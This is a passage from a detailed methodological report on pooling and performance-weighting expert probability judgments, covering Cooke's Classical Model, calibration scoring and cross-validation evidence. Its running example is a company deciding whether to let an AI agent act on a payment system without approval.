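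Researchers disagree about whether it is better to average experts' quantiles or their distributions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, call averaging quantiles "a very common and rather severe mistake". Using equal weights in 49 elicitation studies, they compared two best guesses, the average of the experts' medians and the median of their averaged distributions. Overall, the second was 29% closer to the truth.

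Averaging distributions can make the result too wide, which is the reason to average quantiles instead. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains that this widening happens when the experts are well calibrated, and that averaging quantiles can give too narrow a result when they are overconfident. It proposes a method between the two. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, cites work in which averaging quantiles did better than both the linear and the logarithmic pool when the individual forecasts had large biases.

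The choice therefore depends on how overconfident the experts are. The studies of the four-step question found that experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so the company should average the distributions. The extra width this adds partly makes up for the overconfidence.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Clemen and Winkler (1999) reviewed the evidence in *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis* and concluded that simple averages, which give good and poor forecasters the same weight, generally perform well against more complicated rules. The support is strongest for central estimates, meaning single best guesses. In theory, weights based on past accuracy should do better, but according to *The Simulacrum* (2026), equal weights often outperform them in practice. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

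Part of the explanation is that there is little to gain from unequal weights. Suppose that one engineer's typical error is a quarter larger than another's, and that their errors are unrelated. The best possible weights, 61% for the better engineer and 39% for the other, make the average's typical error only 2% smaller than equal weights do. If a few lucky answers lead the company to give the worse engineer 70% of the weight, the error is 16% larger than with equal weights. *From Many Models, One* (2025) cites a recent result by Elliott and Liao that, under realistic assumptions about forecasters' errors, even the ideal weights may improve little on a simple average.

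The rest of the explanation is that someone has to estimate the weights, usually from too few past forecasts. If so, fitted weights should do better than fixed ones when data are plentiful, and *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) found this in five databases of intensive-care records. But the advantage was less than one percentage point. Compared with the best single model, fitted weights reduced the error by 8.7% and the best fixed rule reduced it by 7.9%.

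Simple averaging also seems to help AI forecasters. *TimeSeek* (2026) tested them on 150 prediction markets and found that averaging two models' probabilities improved the score, although the paper gives no margin of error.

Most of this evidence concerns quantities or fairly common events, and it compares equal weights with unequal ones. It doesn't show whether the company should average probabilities or odds when the answers run from 0.5% to 30%. Seaver (1978) found that the two methods performed about equally well for groups of four people answering general-knowledge questions, but those probabilities were between 5% and 95%, where the two methods give similar results. In one of Tammet and colleagues' simulations, the logarithmic pool scored almost as well as the linear pool even though the linear pool was exactly right.

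The company therefore has to choose according to what it believes about its experts. They disagree about how the payment system works, some have seen things others haven't, and the company can't tell who is right. That is closest to the situation the linear pool fits, so the company should use it and refuse the permission, unless it finds good reason to trust some experts more than others.

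## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the analyst scores experts on test questions and converts the scores into weights, which replace equal weights in a linear pool.

For each question, test or real, experts give the 5%, 50% and 95% points of their distribution. These divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall in these intervals, from lowest to highest, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

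### Two experts and ten test questions

Suppose the company asks ten test questions, such as how many of the agent's changes its engineers reversed last November. The table shows where the true answers fell for the experts who put the probability of an incident at 2% and 0.5%.

| Interval | Expected number | Expert who said 2% | Expert who said 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% point | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
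| 5% to 50% | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 95% | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% point | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

The second expert's ranges should have contained about nine of the ten answers, but they contained three.

Relative entropy measures how far the observed shares *s* are from the expected shares *p*:

*D* = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

It is zero when the two sets of shares match, and an empty interval adds nothing. For the two experts,

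*D* = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.044

*D* = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) = 1.057

The analyst multiplies *D* by twice the number of questions, which gives 0.89 for the first expert and 21.1 for the second. If an expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, this figure approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a figure at least this large, not the probability that the expert being tested is well calibrated. The first expert scores 0.83 and the second 0.0001.

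No one can score higher than 0.83 on ten questions, because half an answer can't fall in an interval. A perfect score of 1 takes at least 20 questions, according to Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Other patterns give these scores:

| Where the ten answers fell | Calibration score | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | The ranges are so wide that nothing falls outside them |
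| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | The ranges are sensible but the middle values are often too high |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | There is one more surprise than in the best pattern |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | Four answers fall outside the ranges |
| 1, 9, 0, 0 | 0.003 | Nine of the middle values are exactly right |

The absurd-looking result in the last row arises because an answer equal to the 50% point counts as falling in the second interval. The score rewards distributions whose four intervals contain the truth as often as they should. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues use a similar case in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* to warn that it does not reward accurate best guesses.

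Hanea and Nane sensibly advise against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05, partly because the chi-squared approximation is poor with only ten questions. The method still gives an expert who scores 0.83 about twice the weight of an equally informative one who scores 0.39, even though their scores may differ only because a few answers fell on different sides of the middle value.

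*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies and found that 75% had calibration scores below 0.05.

### From scores to weights

An expert could score 0.55 by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method also needs a measure of informativeness. The information score compares the expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over all plausible values:

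*I* = 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₄)

Here *r* is the share of the plausible range that each interval covers. The analyst usually sets this range by finding the lowest and highest values among the experts' answers and the true answer, if known, then extending the span between them by 10% at each end. For a percentage, the range can be 0 to 100.

Suppose a question asks what percentage of deliberately broken changes the automatic tests catch. The expert who said 2% answers 30, 50 and 70, so the intervals cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the span, and the information score is 0.55. The expert who said 0.5% answers 40, 50 and 60, which halves the range and roughly doubles the score to 1.15. The score also depends on how the probability is spread within the range. In an example from Hanea and Nane, answers of 15, 17 and 75 score about the same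 as 40, 50 and 60, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

The analyst averages the information score over the test questions and multiplies it by the calibration score *C*:

weight = *C* × *I* if *C* is at least the cut-off α, and 0 otherwise

Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to 100%. If the two experts' average information scores are 0.55 and 1.15, the first gets about 4,000 times as much weight as the second, despite being about half as informative.

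Calibration mostly determines an expert's weight because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. Cooke (2022) reports in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that, within a panel, information scores typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. This is deliberate, as it stops experts from making up for poor calibration by sounding precise and leaves information to separate experts who are about equally well calibrated.

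The next table gives invented scores for all six experts, with no cut-off.

| Probability of an incident | Where the ten answers fell | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0.0001 | 1.15 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 24.4% |
| 2% | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 44.4% |
| 5% | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 6.9% |
| 10% | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 23.1% |
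| 30% | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.014 | 0.90 | 1.2% |

The weighted average is 4.2%, compared with 8.1% under equal weights, so the company would now let the agent run unattended. But if the expert who said 30% had put the 5% point slightly lower on the test question about last November's reversals, the true answer would have fallen just above it. That expert's calibration score would then be 0.10, the weighted average would be 6.0%, and the company would refuse permission.

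Results from real studies can be just as sensitive to the choice of test questions. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes a panel that forecast Dutch office rents, with experts weighted by their answers to 16 test questions. For eight of those questions, removing that question alone changed the combined forecast by about as much as the experts differed from one another.

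The calculation also combines experts' probabilities for one-off events using weights they earned on test questions answered with ranges. Hanea and Nane argue that test questions should have exactly the same format as the real ones, since skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. There is a version of the method for yes-or-no events, but it needs many more test questions, and would need especially many for rare events. If an expert gives each of ten events a 2% chance, the most likely result is that none happens, but this would still occur 35% of the time if the true chance of each were 10%.

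The company can partly avoid the problem by applying the weights to quantities that the probability depends on. The experts could give ranges for the percentage of faults that the tests miss and the number of hours needed to fix a missed fault. The combined distribution of repair times would then give the probability that a fault lasts four hours, which is one of the steps leading to an incident.

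### Setting the cut-off

Cooke lists three ways to set the cut-off. An inclusive cut-off is low enough to give every expert some weight. A statistical threshold, typically 0.05 or 0.01, excludes experts whose calibration is unacceptable. An optimized cut-off is the one that gives the best-scoring combination.

To optimize the cut-off, the analyst treats the experts' combined judgment at each cut-off as an extra expert. The lowest cut-off includes all six experts, the next removes the worst calibrated, and so on until only the best calibrated is left. For each of these six panels, the analyst combines the members' distributions on the test questions, reads off the 5%, 50% and 95% points, and multiplies the resulting calibration and information scores. The panel with the highest product supplies the weights for the real questions.

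For the company, a threshold of 0.05 would remove the experts who said 0.5% and 30%, and the weighted average would be 3.8%. If optimizing the threshold left only the best-calibrated expert, the result would be that expert's estimate of 2%.

Optimizing usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert got all the weight. An expert can get it just by being less bad than the rest. In a study of political violence that *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* re-examined, all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001, yet one received 98% of the weight. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are a much better choice for a panel like that.

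Cooke and Goossens reply that experts given zero weight still contribute to the study. Their knowledge has usually entered it through other experts, and their answers help to set the range of plausible values and show how much the result depends on any one person. This argument is convincing when the experts know much the same things, but less so when the excluded expert is the only one who knows of a particular danger, such as an exposed access token. Ten questions about reversals and repair times would not reveal that knowledge, so the company should read the written reasons of everyone who gets little or no weight.

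Optimizing the cut-off may not be worth the trouble either. In simulations with eight experts and 20 test questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* found that weights with no cut-off did 13–19% better than equal weights on new questions, while optimized weights gained little or nothing. If the company uses the method, it should either include every expert or set a fixed cut-off, and make that choice before seeing the scores.

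### In what sense the weights reward honesty

A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. The usual rules score each question separately and add up the results. Cooke objects that rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality, and gives the example of an expert who says that each of 100 coin tosses has a 50% chance of landing heads. If each toss is scored separately, that expert gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times.

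The Classical Model therefore scores the whole set of answers at once, but this gives a weaker guarantee. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) proves that, as the number of questions grows, experts who state their true beliefs can expect an average calibration score of about one-half when the cut-off is low. Experts who shade their answers can expect a score that falls towards zero, and no gain in information can make up for that. The proof requires a cut-off above zero and assumes that the experts regard the questions as independent. Critics add that the calibration score alone is not a proper scoring rule.

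Ten questions are too few to count as the long run, but a more serious problem is that nobody scores the answers to the real questions before the decision. An engineer who wants the company to refuse could answer every test question honestly, earn a high weight, and then exaggerate the probability of an incident. Hanea and Nane mention mixing test questions and real ones in random order as an option. This works best when the test questions are forecasts, since experts can easily recognize a question about last year as a test.

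### Finding test questions about an AI agent

General knowledge questions are unsuitable for weighting experts' technical judgments. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment that compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers had significantly better calibration and information scores on technical questions, but the two groups did not differ significantly on general knowledge. Scores on a quiz about capital cities would therefore not show whose estimates about payment systems to trust.

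The company has four likely sources.

| Source | A possible question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evaluation results | What percentage of 200 planted faults did the agent notice? | The vendor's staff may have seen the results |
| Incident counts from earlier deployments | How many minutes of failed payments did a similar agent cause at another firm last year? | Someone who worked there may remember |
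| Error rates found in audits | In what percentage of last year's approved changes did auditors find a fault? | The answer depends on what the auditors counted as a fault |
| Short forecasts | How many of the agent's changes will engineers reject between 1 and 14 February? | One unusual fortnight could affect several answers |

Hanea and Nane rank forecasts in the experts' own field as the best test questions. Questions about the past in the same field and forecasts in a neighbouring one are reasonable substitutes, and questions about the past in a neighbouring field are a last resort. Forecasts can be hard to find, as Hemming and colleagues learned when they tried to write questions about the Great Barrier Reef that would resolve within three to six months, although scientists monitor it closely. A software company can find them more easily because engineers already review the agent's changes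 every day. If the experts answer in January, the forecasts can resolve before the permission starts on 1 March.

The best test questions are often about milder versions of the real problem. Cooke and Goossens describe a study of Dutch flood defences in which experts judged how far predictions of extreme water levels would be from the measurements. The test questions were about the same error at lower water levels. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices to test experts who were forecasting future ones. Similarly, the company could test people who will judge long outages by asking them about short ones.

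The test questions should ask about reversed changes, minutes of downtime and near misses rather than counts of serious incidents, because nearly all of those counts would be zero. The method requires a continuous distribution, and an expert who gives zero as both the 5% and the 50% point has not given one. Hemming and colleagues recommend avoiding such questions.

Relevance is a matter of judgment, but Cooke and Goossens suggest imagining that one expert's answers to the test questions were confident and badly wrong, while another's were precise and well calibrated. If the company would still want both experts to have the same influence on the real question, the test questions are not relevant enough. The questions must also call for judgment rather than memory, and the experts need some basis for that judgment. A study of space debris asked how many tracked particles entered orbit in particular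 years. The experts assumed steady growth, but the numbers were close to random, so the questions could not be used to identify who knew more.

At least two people who know the field should review the questions. They can't then serve on the panel.

### How many questions

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten test questions, which is enough to detect only large differences between experts. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if there are no more than 35 real questions and the workshop lasts at least a day. More test questions give better estimates of each expert's skill but take more of the experts' time, and they tire after about two hours.

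Fifteen test questions may provide less evidence than their number suggests if their answers are related. If ten of them concern the same two weeks, a single cloud outage could push all ten answers above every expert's 95th percentile, and even a well-calibrated expert would score badly. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* estimates that in three studies whose questions covered the same kinds of quantity in several regions and periods, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In its simulations with ten questions, 3% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 when the questions were independent, and 14% did when they were strongly related. With 30 questions, the shares were 5% and 39%, so adding more questions of the same kind makes the problem worse.

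The paper's simplest correction is to calculate the score with the effective number of questions. If that number were six for the company's ten questions, the calibration score of the expert who said 0.5% would rise from 0.0001 to 0.005, which is still poor. Estimating the effective number is difficult with so few questions, so the company would do better to choose 15 that cover different systems, months and kinds of failure.

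### Leaks and published answers

An expert who has seen the answers can set very narrow ranges around them and deliberately miss one or two, which gives top scores for both calibration and information. Because calibration scores vary so much, one expert who saw leaked answers could receive nearly all the weight. The risk is greatest when the test questions are about the agent's own evaluation results, since the vendor's specialist may have helped produce them.

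Public benchmark results are poor test questions because anyone can look them up, and an AI model may have learned them in training. The second problem matters if the company includes an AI forecaster on its panel, or if a human expert asks a chatbot for help. Removing the model's web access does not remove what it has already learned. The company should test AI systems only on forecasts, or on internal records that have never left the company.

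Answers can also leak by accident, so the background documents given to experts must not contain them. When experts answer questions about the past remotely, Hanea and Nane recommend that a facilitator sit with each one on a video call. Forecasting questions don't need this supervision because nobody can look up the answers yet.

### Resentment and cost

Managers often worry that experts will refuse to be graded. Cooke and Goossens list this among typical objections and answer that experts actually like it. Their experience covers dozens of panels, but they developed the method and ran many of the studies themselves, and people who hated the idea of a test may have declined to take part. Most of the experts were also advising an outside client. An engineer has more to lose if her own manager learns that she scored 0.0001, particularly because one unlucky answer can change a score a lot.

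Studies usually protect experts by publishing their names and individual answers without linking the two. The Brexit study presented its individual judgments and weights anonymously. Six colleagues on a panel may still recognize each other's reasoning, so the company should have someone outside the engineering department keep the scores and should promise not to use them in performance reviews.

Most of the studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed took one to three person-months. That much work would use up a noticeable part of a $100,000 benefit to the company, and adding 15 test questions to its six-question form would more than triple the form's length. The expense is easier to justify if the company will have to decide on many agents, since it can reuse the scores for similar decisions while the experts and the technology stay much the same.

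Test questions can be worth asking even if the company keeps weighting its experts equally. The company can score the equally weighted combination on them as if it were another expert, and Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to using that combination if its calibration is acceptable.

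## Whether performance weighting beats equal weighting

The company would refuse the permission under equal weighting, which gives a probability of 8.1%, but grant it under performance weighting, which gives 4.2%. Which result deserves more trust depends on how well each method has performed in the past.

The main evidence comes from past panels that used the Classical Model. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analyses 33 studies that clients such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency commissioned between 2006 and March 2015. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 test questions from their own field.

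### Scores on the questions that set the weights

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which usually means a calibration score of at least 0.05. Within a panel, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

Colson and Cooke compared the two methods by treating each combination as one more expert and multiplying its calibration score by its information score. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 32 of the 33 studies, and its score was typically 3.36 times that of equal weighting. The exception was a panel of four experts, where performance weighting doubled the information score but lowered the calibration score from 0.37 to 0.03.

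This comparison favours performance weighting because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to score the result. Suppose the company's six experts were equally skilled and their scores on ten questions differed only by luck. The luckiest would get the most weight, and the weighted combination would probably beat the simple average on those ten questions, but it would have no advantage on the next ten. Optimizing the cut-off adds to the effect, because the analyst picks whichever combination did best on the questions already asked. Equal weights can't gain in this way because they don't depend on anyone's answers.

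Luck greatly affects calibration scores when experts answer only a few questions. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) compares a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert had a 14% chance of scoring higher on calibration with ten questions, and a 24% chance with five.

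Equal weighting did quite well even in this lopsided comparison. Its calibration score was above 0.05 in 32 of the 33 studies, although most of the individual experts scored below 0.05.

### Scores on questions held back

Comparing the methods on the real questions would be best, but those questions are seldom answered in time. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the test questions and scoring the result on the rest. With ten test questions, for example, an analyst might use eight to set the weights and two to score the result. There are 45 ways to choose the eight, so the analyst repeats the calculation 45 times and averages the scores.

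The table shows how Colson and Cooke's results varied with the share of questions used to set the weights. The middle column gives the typical combined score under performance weighting as a multiple of the score under equal weighting.

| Share of questions that set the weights | Score relative to equal weighting | Studies in which performance weighting did better |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 19 of 33 |
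| 50% | 1.28 | 22 of 33 |
| 80% | 1.44 | 26 of 33 |
| 90% | 1.53 | 25 of 33 |
| All, with the same questions scoring the result | 3.36 | 32 of 33 |

Colson and Cooke base their main conclusion on the 80% split. If the methods were equally good, performance weighting would win at least 26 of 33 studies only about one time in a thousand. But performance weighting's typical advantage is much smaller here than in the first comparison, with a score 1.44 times that of equal weighting instead of 3.36 times. The ratio varied widely between studies, from less than half in one to more than seven in another.

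The choice of 80% is open to question. In 2013 Cooke recommended using fewer than half of the questions to set the weights and keeping at least eight for scoring. With ten questions, an 80% split leaves only two for scoring. Colson and Cooke justify the change well, since weights based on a few questions are erratic and unlike those a real study would use. Still, the 80% split is among the most favourable to their method. At 20%, performance weighting won 19 of 33 studies, which could easily be chance. Averaged over all the splits, it won 23 of 33, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. So the advantage is probably real, but its size depends on how the analyst divides the questions.

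In 2014, Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani published the most exhaustive test, which used every possible division of the questions in 62 studies. According to Cooke, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 45 of them, and its typical score was 2.46 times as high. The researchers had split studies with many questions into parts that shared the same experts, so the 62 were not all separate studies. After removing these parts and the studies that were also among their own 33, Colson and Cooke counted 31 wins for performance weighting in 40 studies.

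### Narrower ranges, poorer calibration

The database has since grown to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) repeated the 80% test, and performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the results for the first 33 did not change, it did so in all 16 new ones. Its typical score was 1.63 times that of equal weighting.

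Performance weighting did better because it gave narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, its average calibration score was lower than that of equal weighting (0.43 versus 0.54), but its higher information score more than made up for the difference.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the loss of calibration could matter, although Cooke and colleagues call it modest. If each combination is scored on two questions, a perfectly calibrated combination will average 0.56. The average falls to 0.48 if its 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, and to 0.40 if they contain it 70% of the time. A score of 0.43 would therefore correspond to 90% ranges that contain the truth about three-quarters of the time. This estimate is rough because some studies held back more than two questions for scoring, and because middle values that are consistently too high or too low also reduce the score.

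Whether a narrower range is worth more frequent misses depends on the decision. A much narrower range is very useful for estimating how many engineers the company needs to reverse the agent's changes, even if it misses somewhat more often. When deciding whether to let the agent act without approval, the company mainly needs to avoid underestimating a rare and expensive outage. A combined score that lets narrow ranges make up for missed extremes is a poor measure of how well a method avoids that error.

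Performance weighting may also give better single estimates, but combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights gives most of the improvement over averaging their middle values. In one of the 49 studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle values was 533, but when the analysts combined the full distributions, the middle value was close to 200 with either equal or performance weights. Across the studies, the error from combining distributions was typically only about 13% larger with equal weights than with performance weights, measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

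The advantage of performance weighting also depends on having a well-calibrated expert on the panel. In studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weighting typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weighting on held-back questions, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies. The company's best expert scored 0.83, which would put the company's panel in the first group.

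### Leaving out one question at a time

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested how the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights. Clemen left out one question, set the weights with the rest, predicted the missing answer, and repeated this for every question. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, also left out one question at a time and found that the method's score dropped considerably and that it no longer clearly beat equal weighting. They concluded that writing and scoring test questions might not be worth the effort.

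In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied that the test is biased against performance weighting. Cooke later illustrated this with a coin that one expert gives an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives a 20% chance. After five heads and five tails, the two experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined probability of heads is 50%.

If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the remaining tosses are four times as likely under the 80% expert's view as under the other's. That expert therefore gets four-fifths of the weight, and the combined probability of heads rises to 68%. The analyst then scores this combination on the missing tail, to which it gives only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head also shifts the weights towards the expert who was wrong about the missing toss, so every omitted toss gets a 32% chance. Over all ten tosses, the combination's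 likelihood is only about 1% of what it should be.

The bias is real, and weights can be very sensitive to a single question. In a study of how radioactive material disperses in the atmosphere, one expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which of the 23 questions was left out. But it is unclear how much of the critics' result the bias explains, and in 2008 Cooke suggested only that it might explain part. Cooke also acknowledges that a test has the same bias whenever nearly all the questions are used to set the weights. The 80% test may therefore understate the method's advantage somewhat.

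Clemen's result doesn't really contradict the later ones. A method that wins in 70% of studies should win about 10 of 14, and Clemen found that it won 9. Lin and Cheng's result, based on 40 studies, is harder to dismiss. Colson and Cooke object that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those in the original studies, and that only Eggstaff's program, after corrections, has been shown to match the standard software.

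Cooke's own test in 2008 split the questions in half instead of leaving out one at a time. It covered 13 studies with at least 16 questions each, and used each half to set weights for the other. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Its calibration score was better in 13, the same in 6 and worse in 7. So with at least eight questions in each half, its narrower ranges did not usually worsen calibration. But one failure was severe, with a calibration score of 0.0001 compared with 0.11 for equal weighting.

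### Whether the test measures the right skill

Bolger and Rowe (2014), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, doubt that unequal weights bring any significant benefit, because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is so hard to build. In the company's case, an engineer might get a high weight for predicting the number of reversed changes very well, yet know little about how a fault spreads through the payment system.

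In a reply to Bolger and Rowe that shared their paper's title, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2015) objected that they had ignored the extensive public data on experts' performance. *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), their response, states in its subtitle that only experimental evidence will settle the matter.

Bolger and Rowe have the stronger argument on one point, the limits of cross-validation. It uses test questions both to set the weights and to score them, so it can show that skill carries over between test questions, but not to the question the client cares about. Cooke notes that the answers to the client's questions became known in a few studies, but these are too few to establish a general rule.

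Cooke and colleagues have since tested whether the differences between experts are just luck. For each of the 49 panels, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members, 1,000 times. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have been in the top 5% of the shuffled scores for two or three panels, but it was for 20. They estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

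This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others. It doesn't show that equal weighting must be worse than performance weighting, although Cooke and colleagues conclude that it does. Experts can differ in skill even when ten questions are too few to measure the difference, and badly estimated weights can give worse results than equal ones. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the cross-validation results might not extend to the real questions if the differences arose from conditions specific to the test questions.

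Their 2018 study of ice sheets shows how unstable the weights can be. Twenty experts answered 16 test questions, and the cross-validation calculated weights from 13 questions at a time, in all 560 possible combinations. Eight experts received some weight in at least one combination, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the general method, not any particular set of weights, but the company would be relying on one particular set.

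### Who ran the studies

Most of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Cooke invented it and co-wrote both of the large recent comparisons, and Mazzuchi worked on both the 62-study and 49-study tests. The data are public, and critics such as Clemen, and Lin and Cheng, have used them, but they cover only problems that clients paid to have studied with the Classical Model. Someone could find suitable test questions for those problems, and the method might do worse where that is hard.

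The proponents also score the method by the same measure that sets its weights. Cooke replies that weights based on a score need not do best by that score, and gives an example of weights that did not. Eggstaff's test provides some evidence from a different measure. The median of the performance-weighted distribution was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse the same few hundred questions, so they are far weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. Cooke also describes an earlier experiment that found no significant difference between the methods on this measure.

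Researchers who had mostly used equal weights got a less impressive result. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) applied the Classical Model to the Great Barrier Reef study, with 58 experts in eight groups and 13 questions. The typical group had a calibration score of 0.36 with either equal or optimized weights. The optimized weights gave narrower ranges and raised the typical combined score from 0.41 to 0.50 or 0.60, depending on the version. Hemming and colleagues call this a modest improvement and stress that it isn't guaranteed in other cases. The improvement is probably overstated, because they used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to score the result. In some groups, the optimized weights also gave best guesses less accurate than a typical individual's.

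Based on these studies, performance weighting probably does somewhat better than equal weighting on questions like those tested, mainly by giving narrower ranges.

### From volcanoes to AI agents

Cooke and colleagues list nuclear safety, air pollution, food-borne disease, ice sheets and volcanic hazards among the main uses of performance weighting. None closely resembles a decision about an AI agent, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied performance weighting to AI risk.

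Several recent studies have asked experts about AI risk in other ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts from 37 countries on how severe various harms could be over five years. They qualified with two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, neither of which is evidence of calibration. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al.) compares experts with the group's consensus, which may be wrong. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes panels of language models and mentions Cooke's weighting as earlier work. Its tests use quantities with known answers as stand-ins for risks that nobody can observe directly.

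The lack of known answers is a general problem. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) leaves calibrated expert judgment to future work, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists checking estimates against real outcomes as unresolved. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts often rely on their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risks from AI. The company has more evidence to work with because it can count rejected changes and minutes of downtime.

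Even so, there are three reasons to expect less from the method here than in the 49 studies.

AI systems change quickly, so experts may earn their weights on questions about one agent and then judge a later one with a new model and new tools. Someone who knew the old agent's behavior well could be confidently wrong about the new one. Volcanoes change too, and experts used the Classical Model throughout an eruption on Montserrat that lasted from 1995 to 2018, but they were judging the same volcano the whole time.

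Serious incidents are also rare, so the company needs experts who can tell a probability of 0.5% from one of 5%. Ten test questions provide almost no evidence of this ability, because a well-calibrated expert should have only about one answer outside the 90% ranges. Most of the evidence for the method concerns ranges for quantities, not probabilities of single unlikely events.

Skill on frequent, short-term questions may not extend to predicting severe harms. Predicting how many changes engineers will reject in a fortnight takes familiarity with the agent's everyday mistakes, while predicting a four-hour outage also takes knowledge of the agent's access, the tests and the night shift. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was only weakly related to long-run estimates, which gives some reason for caution, though a 90-day permission requires forecasting much less far ahead.

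The company would need to be about 80% confident that the performance-weighted figure of 4.2% is right, rather than the equal-weighted 8.1%, before granting the permission. At that level of confidence, the weighted average of the two figures is about 5%, which is the limit. Performance weighting won in 86% of the 49 studies, but that percentage doesn't measure how likely the 4.2% figure is to be right, and the company's result depends on one answer to one test question. This evidence doesn't support 80% confidence, so the company should keep the equal weights and refuse the permission.

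It could still gather better evidence for later decisions. In January the experts could forecast rejected changes, failed payments and downtime for February, and separately for March to May. The February results would set the weights, and the March to May results would show whether the weighted combination beat the simple average. This would work even if the agent had no permission to act without approval, because it would keep proposing changes for engineers to approve.

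One panel would not be enough to settle whether performance weighting beats equal weighting. In Cooke's simulations, it took about 11 studies with ten questions each to distinguish mild overconfidence, where 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, from severe overconfidence, where they contain it 60% of the time. Companies that run similar agents would learn much faster by pooling their scores.

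## Running Delphi rounds and structured discussion

The company could let the six experts read one another's reasons and answer again, instead of averaging or weighting their first answers. If the expert who said 30% knows of a weakness in the payment system, the other five can then take it into account. But people also change their answers because they dislike standing alone, and the company may not be able to tell whether the experts learned something or gave in to pressure.

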